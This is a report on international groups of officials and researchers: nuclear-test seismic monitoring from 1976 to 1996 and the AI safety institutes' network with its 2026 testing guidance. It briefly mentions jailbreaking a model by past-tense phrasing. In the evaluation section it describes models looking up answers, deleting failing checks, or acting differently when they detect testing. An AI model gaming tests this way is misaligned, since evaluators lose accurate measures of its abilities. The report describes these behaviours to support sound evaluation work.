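# International groups of government officials and AI researchers: design and track record

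## What officials-and-researchers groups are and how their results can be judged

An officials-and-researchers group is a body in which government officials and technical researchers from three or more countries meet repeatedly to exchange information or do joint work. Several have formed around artificial intelligence since 2023, including a network of state testing institutes and a panel of government-nominated experts. Members share findings on what the newest AI systems can do, how people attack or misuse them, and which safety methods work. An earlier group of this kind began working on the detection of nuclear tests in 1976.

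### Why governments want them

The companies that build the strongest AI models hold most of the knowledge about them. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), outsiders often do not know which data a model was trained on, what safety problems came up during development, or how the model did on internal tests. The leading companies also run internal models more capable than anything the public can use. An independent laboratory cannot afford to rebuild such a model to check it, since development costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of the secrecy protects trade secrets and security, but some may hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed data, and an outsider has trouble telling which.

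The companies are concentrated in two countries. Of the "notable" models produced in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. "Notable" covers record test scores, heavy citation, wide use or high cost, so the figures are only a rough guide to who builds the strongest systems. The risks are spread across more countries, because when hospitals and banks in many countries build on a model trained in one, a single flaw turns up in all of them. Capabilities also improve from month to month while major legislation takes years, which gives governments a reason to want a quicker way of finding out what is happening.

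International coordination has drawbacks, which Bengio and colleagues list as less national sovereignty, less room for countries to try different rules, and long negotiations. A group that only exchanges information avoids much of this because its members don't have to agree on rules. But it cannot make companies disclose anything, so officials can share only what their own governments have learned, and a government that knows little about the newest models has little to share.

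### Four terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the newest model behind a popular chatbot. That model may well no longer qualify in a year, so a group with a mandate over "frontier models" covers a changing set of models.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and also the research on how to do this. Because scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, much current research uses a working definition, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The glossary of Bengio and colleagues also includes human values and norms, and whose values these are depends on the context. Officials from very different political systems will probably find the narrower wording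 easier to agree on. An everyday failure of alignment is sycophancy, such as when a chatbot tells its user that a hopeless business plan is brilliant.

An attack vector is a route by which someone can make an AI system fail, steal it, or use it to attack something else. The wording of a prompt can be an attack vector. Writing prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is called "jailbreaking", and researchers have done it just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

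An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The term here includes institutes that now have other names. Britain's institute, UK AISI, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year. In December 2025, the institutes' joint body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

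### Who speaks for whom

Diplomats sort international talks into tracks. Track 1 means talks between governments, such as the US–China channel on AI. Track 2 means talks only among non-officials, such as professors, company scientists and retired generals. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but serving officials attend in a personal capacity.

The track number describes participants' authority, not their expertise. A scientist at a safety institute takes part in Track 1 when she represents the institute at a meeting of governments, and in Track 1.5 when she speaks for herself at a private dialogue. There she can think aloud, and her government can disown what she says. This freedom makes unofficial talks attractive, but it is also a weakness because someone still has to take the results to people who can act on them.

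### Sharing, reporting and responding

People who discuss telling others about AI dangers tend to conflate three activities. A speaker distinguished them at a workshop on AI incidents held on 14 May 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) lists the speaker as Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies support. The distinction is therefore the Forum's, not an official US position. NIST's opening slides divide the work by cause, with attacks on AI systems in one workstream and misuse and malfunction in another.

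The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives the fullest statement and compares the three roughly as follows.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time | After an incident, within a set period | At once, as soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
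| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Who | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Suppose a company finds that a phrase switches off its model's safeguards. Telling rival companies and a few safety institutes is information sharing. If a criminal then uses the phrase to do serious damage and the law requires the company to tell a regulator, doing so is incident reporting. Closing the criminal's account and repairing the safeguard is incident response.

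This separation matters in practice because sharing depends on trust. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will hold back if what they say in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report. It therefore thinks near misses and odd signals that fall below the threshold for a formal report belong in the voluntary channel. The Forum also points out that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond. Its members have an obvious interest in keeping regulators out of voluntary channels, but its argument that companies would hold back seems sound.

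Other writers use these terms more loosely. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines incident reporting as both documenting and sharing cases of failure or misuse, which covers two columns of the table. The Forum's scheme also fits relations between states badly, because there is no authority above them to receive a report. The useful term there is incident notification, which means a prompt message from one party to another that a specific harmful or dangerous AI event has happened. An event triggers it, as with reporting, and it often depends on goodwill, as sharing does.

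### Confidence-building measures

Much of the thinking behind these groups comes from arms control. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or an exchange of data, that lowers the risk of states misreading each other. Ioana Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces the practice through the US–Soviet hotline of 1963, the two countries' 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, in which 35 states agreed to tell each other about major military activities.

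An early attempt to carry the idea over to today's kind of AI was a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted in 2023. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list the six types of measure that participants picked out:

- crisis hotlines;
- incident sharing;
- model, transparency and system cards, which are documents setting out a model's intended uses, limits and test results;
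- content provenance and watermarks, which help people tell whether AI made a text or picture;
- collaborative red teaming, in which several parties try to break a system together, and table-top exercises, in which they rehearse a crisis;
- sharing of datasets and evaluations.

The workshop participants acknowledged several weaknesses. A hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 the Chinese military declined a call from the US defence secretary after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. The participants could not settle which model behaviours count as an "incident", or why a company would voluntarily report its own. Outsiders also have few ways to check a system card. These difficulties do not depend on how capable the models are, so the progress since 2023 has not removed them.

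Puscas sorts measures into those for transparency, cooperation and constraint, and finds that states have agreed to constraints less often in multilateral settings than in bilateral or regional ones. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promised to file yearly declarations on subjects such as laboratories and outbreaks, but their filings have been few and inconsistent, mostly for lack of will. Some states sent in wrong information merely because they were short of time or their agencies had not talked to each other. The convention also had a measure to promote contacts between scientists, including joint research, which is close to the purpose of an officials-and-researchers group, but the treaty's review conference deleted that measure in 2011.

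In May 2024 UNIDIR also asked delegates from a range of states to score possible AI measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact. Track 2 exchanges between scientists scored 3.5 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. A new international mechanism for exchanges on AI safety scored 2.8 and 3.1, and a formal UN expert group on confidence-building measures scored 2.5 and 2.7. The sample was small and Puscas treats the scores as illustrative, but the delegates preferred more discussion to new institutions. She suggests that some feared duplicated work and that small delegations may lack the people to staff another forum.

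### Six design choices

Groups differ in membership, mandate, secrecy, secretariat, meeting rhythm and output.

What a group can exchange depends on its members. A few close allies can trust each other with more, but a group without the United States and China lacks the two countries that made nearly nine in ten of 2024's notable models. It also matters whether companies take part and whether the officials have any say over policy at home.

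The Frontier Model Forum warns that if a mandate is too vague, members may receive more useless material than they can handle, or an important finding may reach nobody because nobody was responsible for receiving it. The March 2025 information-sharing agreement among the Forum's companies covers only three kinds of information: flaws in models, threats to them (such as attack vectors), and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It also limits what recipients may do with the material.

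Some groups publish everything, some disclose nothing, and others meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. UNIDIR ran its 2024 workshop under this rule. Stricter rules let members safely say more, but they also leave outsiders less able to check the results.

The secretariat is the staff who draft documents, circulate them and follow up with members. It is easy to overlook, but the Forum had to set up legal and technical safeguards to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law before its members could exchange anything sensitive. The states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed in 2016 that their national experts on cyber security would meet at least three times a year. An AI group that meets once a year will spend part of each meeting discussing models that companies have already replaced.

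These groups may produce a report, a test method, a set of guidelines or nothing in writing. Written work also goes out of date. Critics of the biological weapons declarations, for example, have complained that the forms were falling behind the science.

### Five levels of result

How far did a group get? The answers fall on five levels, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The group met. A dated agenda, an attendance list or a communiqué is enough, and accounts from two participants are better than one from the host.
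2. Members exchanged information. Someone who took part has to state what kind of information passed and to whom. A communiqué about a "fruitful exchange" does not show it.
3. The group made a joint product. The product itself is the evidence, if contributors from more than one country worked on it.
4. Someone used the product. This evidence should come from the user: a regulator's text that adopts the guidance, or a laboratory's test procedure that follows the method.
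5. A decision changed. This takes a record of the decision, a link to the group's work, and some reason to think the decision would have gone differently without it.

The fifth level is very hard to establish because ministers and company heads hear from many people before they decide, and group members have an incentive to claim credit. The levels also don't have to be reached in order. For example, a warning over a hotline can change a decision within an hour even if no one has written a joint report.

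Results at the lower levels can be judged with a set of questions that Puscas takes from a 2013 report by UN experts on outer space. For any measure that a state promises, the questions are who will be able to confirm that the state carried it out, what would show it, why confirmation matters, and when and how it takes place. A group that cannot answer these questions about its own work is hard to judge, whatever it achieves.

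### What silence in the record means

Confidential exchanges are meant to leave little public record. Publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it helps attackers, and a member whose private remarks appear in a newspaper will say less next time. The most valuable exchanges may therefore be the least publicly documented.

The companies' sharing agreement involves no governments so far, so it is not an officials-and-researchers group, but its results are just as difficult to judge from outside. In November 2025, some eight months after the signing, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". At that point, an outsider could have confirmed little beyond the signing. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*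 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. By May, the Forum was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it named no flaw, model or date. The claim that members shared information is modest, and the Forum is in a position to know. The improvements would count as a fourth- or fifth-level result, but the only evidence for them is the Forum's own statement.

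The sensible score for such a case is the highest level the evidence supports, with the levels above it marked "unknown". It would be a mistake to score it as a failure or to assume it quietly succeeded.

A missing report or warning sometimes counts against a group. If the mandate called for a yearly report and none appeared, the group missed its own target. If a government that should have received a warning says publicly that it did not, the channel failed on that occasion, though it may have worked well on others.

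## The Group of Scientific Experts on detecting nuclear tests, 1976 to 1996

In 1976, the Group of Scientific Experts began work on detecting nuclear tests. Its members were seismologists and officials appointed by their governments. They used this short name in place of a formal title of about twenty words on international cooperation in detecting and identifying seismic events. The group left an unusually full public record because it reported after every session to its parent body, the Geneva disarmament conference, where both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. The conference has been called the Conference on Disarmament since 1984.

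The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held their own test-ban talks from 1977 to 1980 but did not reach a treaty. The negotiations that produced one began in 1994. The group therefore spent most of its twenty years designing a monitoring system while no treaty negotiations were under way.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

If a country sets off a nuclear device deep enough underground, no radioactive debris reaches the surface, and other countries have to detect the explosion from the shaking of the ground. Earthquakes shake the ground too, and a single station typically picks up ten or more seismic events a day.

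Earthquakes and explosions produce different mixes of seismic waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. According to *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, this sends out mostly S waves, which move the ground at right angles to their path. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and sends out mostly P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path. Depth also helps analysts tell the two apart, since nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down. Analysts work out an event's location and depth by comparing when its waves reached several stations, so they need stations in many countries, preferably including the country under suspicion.

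Small explosions are hard to detect. *The GSE Story*, a history by the Italian seismologist and group member Console (2025), cites a 1969 study by experts from ten countries. They judged that tests of ten kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere, but that tests below one kiloton were difficult to detect, especially if the tester muffled the signal. A tester might also hide an explosion by setting it off soon after a nearby earthquake. Ringdal (1987) notes that scientists had foreseen this in 1958.

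Those scientists had met in Geneva that July, and the British delegation had proposed a network of 160 to 170 listening posts on land, each with about ten sensors. The network, which was never built, would have identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest. Soviet experts estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, and American experts estimated 100.

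### A standing group with a narrow task

Experts met again from time to time until July 1973. After that meeting, two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional gatherings would not produce results. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate and a steady agenda. Sweden proposed this to the conference, which set up the group on 22 July 1976.

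Member states of the conference could send whom they liked, and other states could join by invitation. Console's attendance list shows that the Soviet Union and most of its allies missed the first session in August 1976 but joined within a year. Experts from 30 states took part between 1980 and early 1984, with China as an observer. The World Meteorological Organization sent representatives because the group planned to transmit seismic messages over the organization's weather network.

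The group met for four weeks a year, according to Dahlman's *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013). Dahlman became chairman in 1983 after the death of Ulf Ericsson, a fellow Swede, and they were the group's only chairmen in twenty years. Hundreds of people in national institutes did most of the work between sessions, building stations, writing software and running small trials.

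For political reasons, the group's mandate covered only seismology, which left out the detection of airborne radioactivity and of sound waves in the air and sea. The mandate also left each government to decide for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. The group's data centres would only work out the event's location, time and size. Dahlman adds that states did not treat the work as a substitute for negotiations or as a promise to start them. This probably made it easier for governments that did not want a test ban to send their experts.

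By March 1978 the group had agreed on a design with more than 50 stations, an international data exchange and several data centres. Stations would routinely send "Level I" data, which were measurements such as a signal's arrival time and strength. They would send "Level II" data, the full recording of the wave, only on request, because these recordings were far too large for the telex lines of the day.

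The group adopted its reports by consensus, which gave every government a veto over the text. The drafting method helped to make this workable. For the third report, published by the Conference on Disarmament (1984), members submitted more than 200 national papers, which five study groups condensed between sessions. The scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal of Norway, then compiled a draft, and the full group worked through three versions over three sessions. Everyone had to agree on the main text and the technical instructions, but summaries of national research went into appendices as the views of individual countries, so a government could record its findings without persuading everyone else. Members also reported privately to their governments. Basham (1977), a Canadian member, wrote a confidential account of the fourth session.

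The group still had political disputes. A progress report from the Conference on Disarmament (1986) records one about the group's future work. Some delegations considered this work "organically linked" with progress towards a treaty, while others thought such matters lay outside a technical group's responsibilities. The report gives both positions without choosing between them. At the time, three of the five study groups had one convenor from a NATO country and one from the Soviet bloc. Convenors from Canada and East Germany, for example, led the work on stations.

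### Three tests of the system

The group ran three large trials, each called a Group of Scientific Experts' Technical Test (GSETT-1, GSETT-2 and GSETT-3). The recordings were mainly of earthquakes, which gave the group plenty of data for testing the system.

| | GSETT-1 | GSETT-2 | GSETT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale operation | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | From 1 January 1995 until early 2000 |
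| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | The same three and Canberra | Washington |
| Data | Measurements | Measurements and waveforms | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, others on request |

Institutions in the host countries ran the centres. The "Moscow" centre was at a hydrometeorological research institute in Obninsk, about 100 kilometres away, where a machine punched incoming messages onto paper tape for a computer to read. The Washington centre worked under a contract from the Pentagon's research agency. Its staff used a Swedish program to match signals to events, as the group's procedures required, and they describe this in *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* (Romney, Campanella and colleagues, 1986).

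The weather network was the weak point in GSETT-1. The *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) reports that about a quarter of the data that stations sent never reached any centre. On average, 89% of the data from northern-hemisphere stations arrived, but only 44% from the southern hemisphere, where stations were already scarce. The group had planned a fourth centre in Lima but ran out of time to prepare it, and the circuits to Peru could not carry the traffic.

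The group thought organisational faults, such as wrong message headers and countries that signed up late, were probably the largest cause of poor transmission. The two weeks it had allowed for establishing reliable links proved much too short. Around 30% of the messages that arrived were duplicates, and one message arrived 24 times. The three centres also requested missing data independently, so stations had to resend the same message more than once. Of the retransmissions that Stockholm requested and received, 58% came too late for its analysis. Because each centre worked from a different set of messages, the centres' lists of events also differed.

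The group recommended at least six weeks of preparation, three months' notice to the weather organisation, weekly status reports and coordinated requests for missing data. It also repeated its call for digital stations, because reading signals off paper records had been so laborious. Some of its work was already in use outside arms control, as the 1985 edition of the International Seismic Code, a standard format for exchanging earthquake data, had incorporated the message scheme from GSETT-1.

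A more basic problem was that analysts at a data centre could not recheck a measurement without seeing the waveform. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data, and by 1988 the group was drafting a design that used waveforms as well as measurements, according to a progress report by the Conference on Disarmament. GSETT-2 tested this design on 42 consecutive days of data. National centres sent more than 80,000 waveform segments, and high-speed links connected the four international centres, including a satellite link between Moscow and Washington that began operating a week into the test.

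The communications now worked well, but the analysis was less satisfactory. In preliminary results published by the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the study-group convenors reported that analysts could match fewer than half of the reported signals to an event. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four centres. Waveforms improved the depth estimates, but the estimated locations of larger earthquakes were scattered away from the plate boundaries where they should have been. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the system picked up many small quarry blasts and rock bursts there, while coverage of Africa and South America remained thin.

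The convenors also acknowledged that the group had "not yet" addressed how to identify the source of an event, which they called crucial for governments watching for violations. The conference had set up the group fifteen years earlier to "detect and identify" seismic events. The group had built and tested a way to collect evidence, but had left national experts to determine whether an event was a bomb or an earthquake.

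After GSETT-2, the group replaced the several centres with one, which removed the problem of conflicting lists. It also split the network into primary stations, which sent data continuously, and auxiliary stations, which sent data on request. GSETT-3 tested this arrangement at close to full size. The group had planned for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, but 43 and 90 took part, leaving the primary network 15 stations short. By the time the test began, treaty negotiators were already at work in the same conference.

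### From the tests to the treaty

The conference negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. The negotiating mandate directed the negotiators to take the group's work into account, according to the text reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organisation. They kept the two-tier network, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, and the single international data centre. They also left each state to judge what the data meant.

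The group's experimental centre in Washington also developed and tested procedures and software, which it handed over to the treaty organisation's provisional staff in Vienna. The Washington centre stayed open until March 2000 while Vienna built up its own centre. The group clearly reached the fourth of the five levels of result, because someone else used its product, and there is a good case that it reached the fifth for the design of the seismic network.

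The treaty has not entered into force, but work on the network went ahead, and in 2013 Dahlman described its seismic part as largely in place.

### The group or the end of the Cold War?

The timing suggests that the group did not bring about the treaty. A workable method of verification removes one objection to a test ban, but governments must also want the ban. By early 1985 the group had shown that rival blocs could exchange seismic data every day, yet treaty negotiations did not begin for another nine years. In that time the Soviet Union held its last test, in 1990, and then collapsed, and the United States held its last test in 1992. The 1958 experts had also designed a monitoring system, which their governments never built.

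The evidence that the group shaped the form of the monitoring is much stronger. Dahlman traces the treaty's monitoring system back to the group's 1978 design. Ringdal (1996) called seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four detection technologies, largely because of the group's work. Dahlman chaired the group and Ringdal was its scientific secretary, so neither is a neutral judge, but a comparison with the other technologies supports their view. All four faced the same politics and negotiating deadline, and the group had worked on only one. Two of the others, listening for low-frequency sound in the air and detecting radioactive noble gases, were still at an early stage of development when the treaty was negotiated. The comparison is imperfect because seismology had a head start. Before the group existed, governments already ran earthquake stations for their own reasons, and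 the 1969 study had sketched a global network of 50 to 100 stations.

The group's later progress is also hard to separate from the changes around it. A direct Moscow–Washington data link would have been politically harder to request in 1984 than in 1991, and the Soviet Union would probably not have accepted a single centre in the American capital during the Cold War. Better technology helped too. The telex links of the 1970s carried about 80 bits a second, which was too slow for sending waveforms, whereas by 1991 the system was exchanging around three megabytes of data a day.

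The end of the Cold War probably explains why there was a treaty to sign in 1996, but the treaty's seismic network was ready because of the group. Without it, the negotiators would have had to design the network during two years of talks, or discover after signing that a quarter of the data was going missing.

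## The international network of government AI safety institutes

The Network consists of ten public bodies, most of them AI safety institutes. It is the closest counterpart in AI to the Group of Scientific Experts, which had a parent conference, a chairman and four weeks of meetings a year. The Network has no parent body and meets for a few days at a time.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments agreed to work together on AI safety science. The Network's founding text, the Seoul Statement of Intent, called for institutes whose work would fit together but did not define goals or methods. It suggested that members might coordinate research, share information and develop tests together, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Germany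 and Italy signed the statement, but the US government left them off the list of members it announced that September and included Kenya instead. Germany and Italy therefore take part only through the European Union. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The US institute chaired the first meeting, which opened in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024), the members agreed on a mission statement that named four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries in sharing information. They also reported on a pilot joint test of an AI model.

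In a separate statement on risk assessment, the members agreed that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Few people would dispute these principles, so they were easy to agree on. The members left the harder question of how to apply them for discussion at the meeting.

The announcement with money attached was "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content, meaning text, pictures and sound made by AI. The worries included fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children. The money did not go into a common fund, because each donor kept control of its own share:

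- the US aid agency USAID, $3.8 million;
- the Knight Foundation, $3 million;
- South Korea, $1.8 million a year for four years;
- Australia, about $1.4 million a year;
- the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies support, $1 million;
- the Omidyar Network, $250,000.

These sums total about $11.3 million, counting one year of the Korean and Australian money. USAID's share was for responsible AI in its partner countries, and synthetic content was one part of that, so the amount for the announced purpose was probably smaller.

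On the same day, the United States set up a task force to test AI models for national security risks, with members from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other departments. Because the task force was purely American, the most sensitive testing was outside the Network from the start.

### How the Network runs

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, shortly before the San Francisco meeting. They thought the Network was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single organisation. At the time it had no secretariat and no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. Staff at the British and American institutes organised the meetings and circulated information, and their governments paid for this work.

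According to CSIS, members worked by consensus or chose which projects to join. They had signed statements of intent rather than a treaty, so a government could decline to join a project without breaking any rule.

The members also had very unequal resources and powers. CSIS put the British institute's budget at about £50 million a year and most others' at around $10 million. The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff, while Kenya and Australia had yet to say whether they would create institutes. Only the European Union's AI Office had the job of enforcing rules on companies.

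That last difference makes it harder for the institutes to share what companies disclose. A developer may voluntarily let the British institute test an unreleased model, but would hesitate if the results also went to a regulator in Brussels. Adan and colleagues advised against seeking early access to models for the whole Network, partly for this reason and partly because technical details could leak to rivals or to governments with weaker computer security.

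Companies and civil society groups take part as guests. In San Francisco they joined the technical sessions along with academics and scientists from governments outside the Network. Industry representatives also attended the later meetings in San Diego and Seoul. The official accounts of these meetings do not list the companies that attended, so outsiders can't tell how much any one company influenced the discussion.

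### A new name in San Diego

CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. At the meeting, the Network adopted a new name that described its work as measurement, evaluation and science. Britain became Network Coordinator, and UK AISI committed to turning the members' discussions into detailed guidance during 2026.

In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), ministers presented the change as a "re-focus" that would help testing methods keep up with the technology. There is a reasonable case for this, since most of the institutes are small and CSIS had warned them in 2024 against trying to cover every part of AI safety. All ten governments could also still support work on measurement. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their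 names, and in 2026 NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the name of its industry consortium (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, 2026).

MLex's headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reflects the less friendly reading of the change. The British press release supports this reading to some extent. It uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name, and the reason it gives for building public trust is that trust helps people adopt AI.

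The network's work is better evidence of its focus than its name. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists eight points on which members agreed after meeting in San Diego. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and consider how models perform in different languages. One of the five open questions is whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. In 2024 the same members had published a joint statement on assessing risk and a research agenda on reducing the harm from synthetic content. The San Diego summary does not cover that research agenda.

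The Network has retreated, at least in its published work, from reducing risks to measuring what models can do. But the narrower task suited its members better. Within eight months they had finished guidance that a tester could follow step by step, which no one could have done with the six adjectives from 2024.

### The July 2026 guidance

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. At the same time, UK AISI announced the Network's first best practice document in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

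The document, the Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. It deals with tests that software marks, often with a second AI model as the marker, and assumes that the evaluator is using questions somebody else has written. Its authors left out a good deal:

- how to build new tests or interpret results;
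- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools;
- tests of how a model is inclined to behave;
- studies of whether a model makes people better at a task, such as a dangerous one.

A government worried about catastrophic misuse would probably start with the items on that list. The members say they may cover those items later, and they have promised to focus particularly on agents.

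Much of the practical advice concerns elicitation, which means adjusting the prompt and settings to bring out a model's full ability. A badly worded prompt makes a capable model look weak. Too much adjustment makes a model look stronger than it is, because the evaluator ends up with a prompt that suits those particular test questions.

The remedy is to split the questions into three sets. An evaluator uses two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, then tries prompts and settings on another 70–80%. The evaluator leaves the remaining 20–30% unseen until the end and bases the reported score only on those. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for exploring, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score.

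A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose an evaluator skips the split and tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions. Suppose also that the prompts are equally good, so that with any of them the model would get 60% right in the long run. On 50 questions, chance alone moves a score by about seven percentage points in a typical run:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07

If chance affected each prompt independently, the best of the 20 would score about 73% on average, and reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by 13 points. The real error would be smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same questions and their chance errors are partly correlated, but the score would still be too high. Scoring the chosen prompt on 50 new questions removes this bias.

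The fresh score is still imprecise, because with 50 questions the usual 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way. The paper calls its percentages a rule of thumb for this sort of reason, and says the absolute number of questions matters more. It also advises evaluators to calculate beforehand how many questions they need, and to publish the uncertainty with the result.

The guidance also covers ways a test can mislead. A model may look up the answers online or delete a check that it is failing. It may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, and it can recognise this without mentioning it. Evaluators should therefore read transcripts as well as total scores, and check samples of the automatic marking against human judgement.

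With this document, the Network has reached the third of the five levels of result, a joint product. It is unknown whether evaluators have begun to use the document.

### What evaluators should publish

Three members also wrote papers on questions left open after San Diego, which UK AISI summarised. The Canadian institute wrote about disclosure. It argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test but withhold material that would help an attacker. This includes sensitive test questions on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and what evaluators have learned about jailbreaks.

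A second reason to withhold questions is that public ones can end up in the next model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory. But secrecy conflicts with the members' view that others should be able to repeat a result, because an outside scientist cannot rerun a test without the questions.

Another institute could get round this by repeating the test in confidence, which a network of governments ought to be good at. In 2024, Adan and colleagues proposed formal channels for such exchanges, but they thought tests that touched on national security might have to stay among countries that already share intelligence. The Canadian advice on what to publish does not settle what the ten members should tell one another.

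The French institute's paper is about working with little money or time. It recommends asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then running a quick, cheap test before a thorough one. Singapore's paper is about whole AI systems, meaning a model plus the tools and software around it. A bank's customer assistant, for instance, may fail in ways that a test of the model alone would not reveal. The members published no such paper on the two remaining questions, about risk models and how flexible report templates should be.

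### The American role

Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the Network's coordinating function has become "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. The claim is a passing remark in a case study of the British institute, but it has some support. American experts helped lead the 2024 pilot test. For the later exercise on safety in different languages, however, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names every member of the Network except the United States.

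"Nominal" may be a fair description of American participation in joint testing, but it does not fit the guidance, where American influence is easy to see. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and noted in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the agreement reached there reflected many of its own efforts, including a draft NIST guide to automated testing. The July document openly builds on that draft and repeatedly refers readers to it for detail. It also cites a paper that UK AISI and CAISI wrote together. Rost could not have taken the July document into account, because it appeared three months after his paper.

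In its statement, CAISI says it takes part in the Network to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and it promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. In a slide presentation the following month, NIST (2026) listed shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI among the centre's main tasks. All ten governments have national interests, though CAISI has stated the American ones openly. These interests do little harm to advice on splitting test questions, which applies equally well to American and French models. They would matter much more if the members tried to agree on how dangerous a model must be before someone should hold it back.

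The centre has changed again since the Seoul meeting. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (2026), its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The European Union, a member of the Network, regulates American technology.

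The US center is also short of people and money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The center had no permanent director, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials there.

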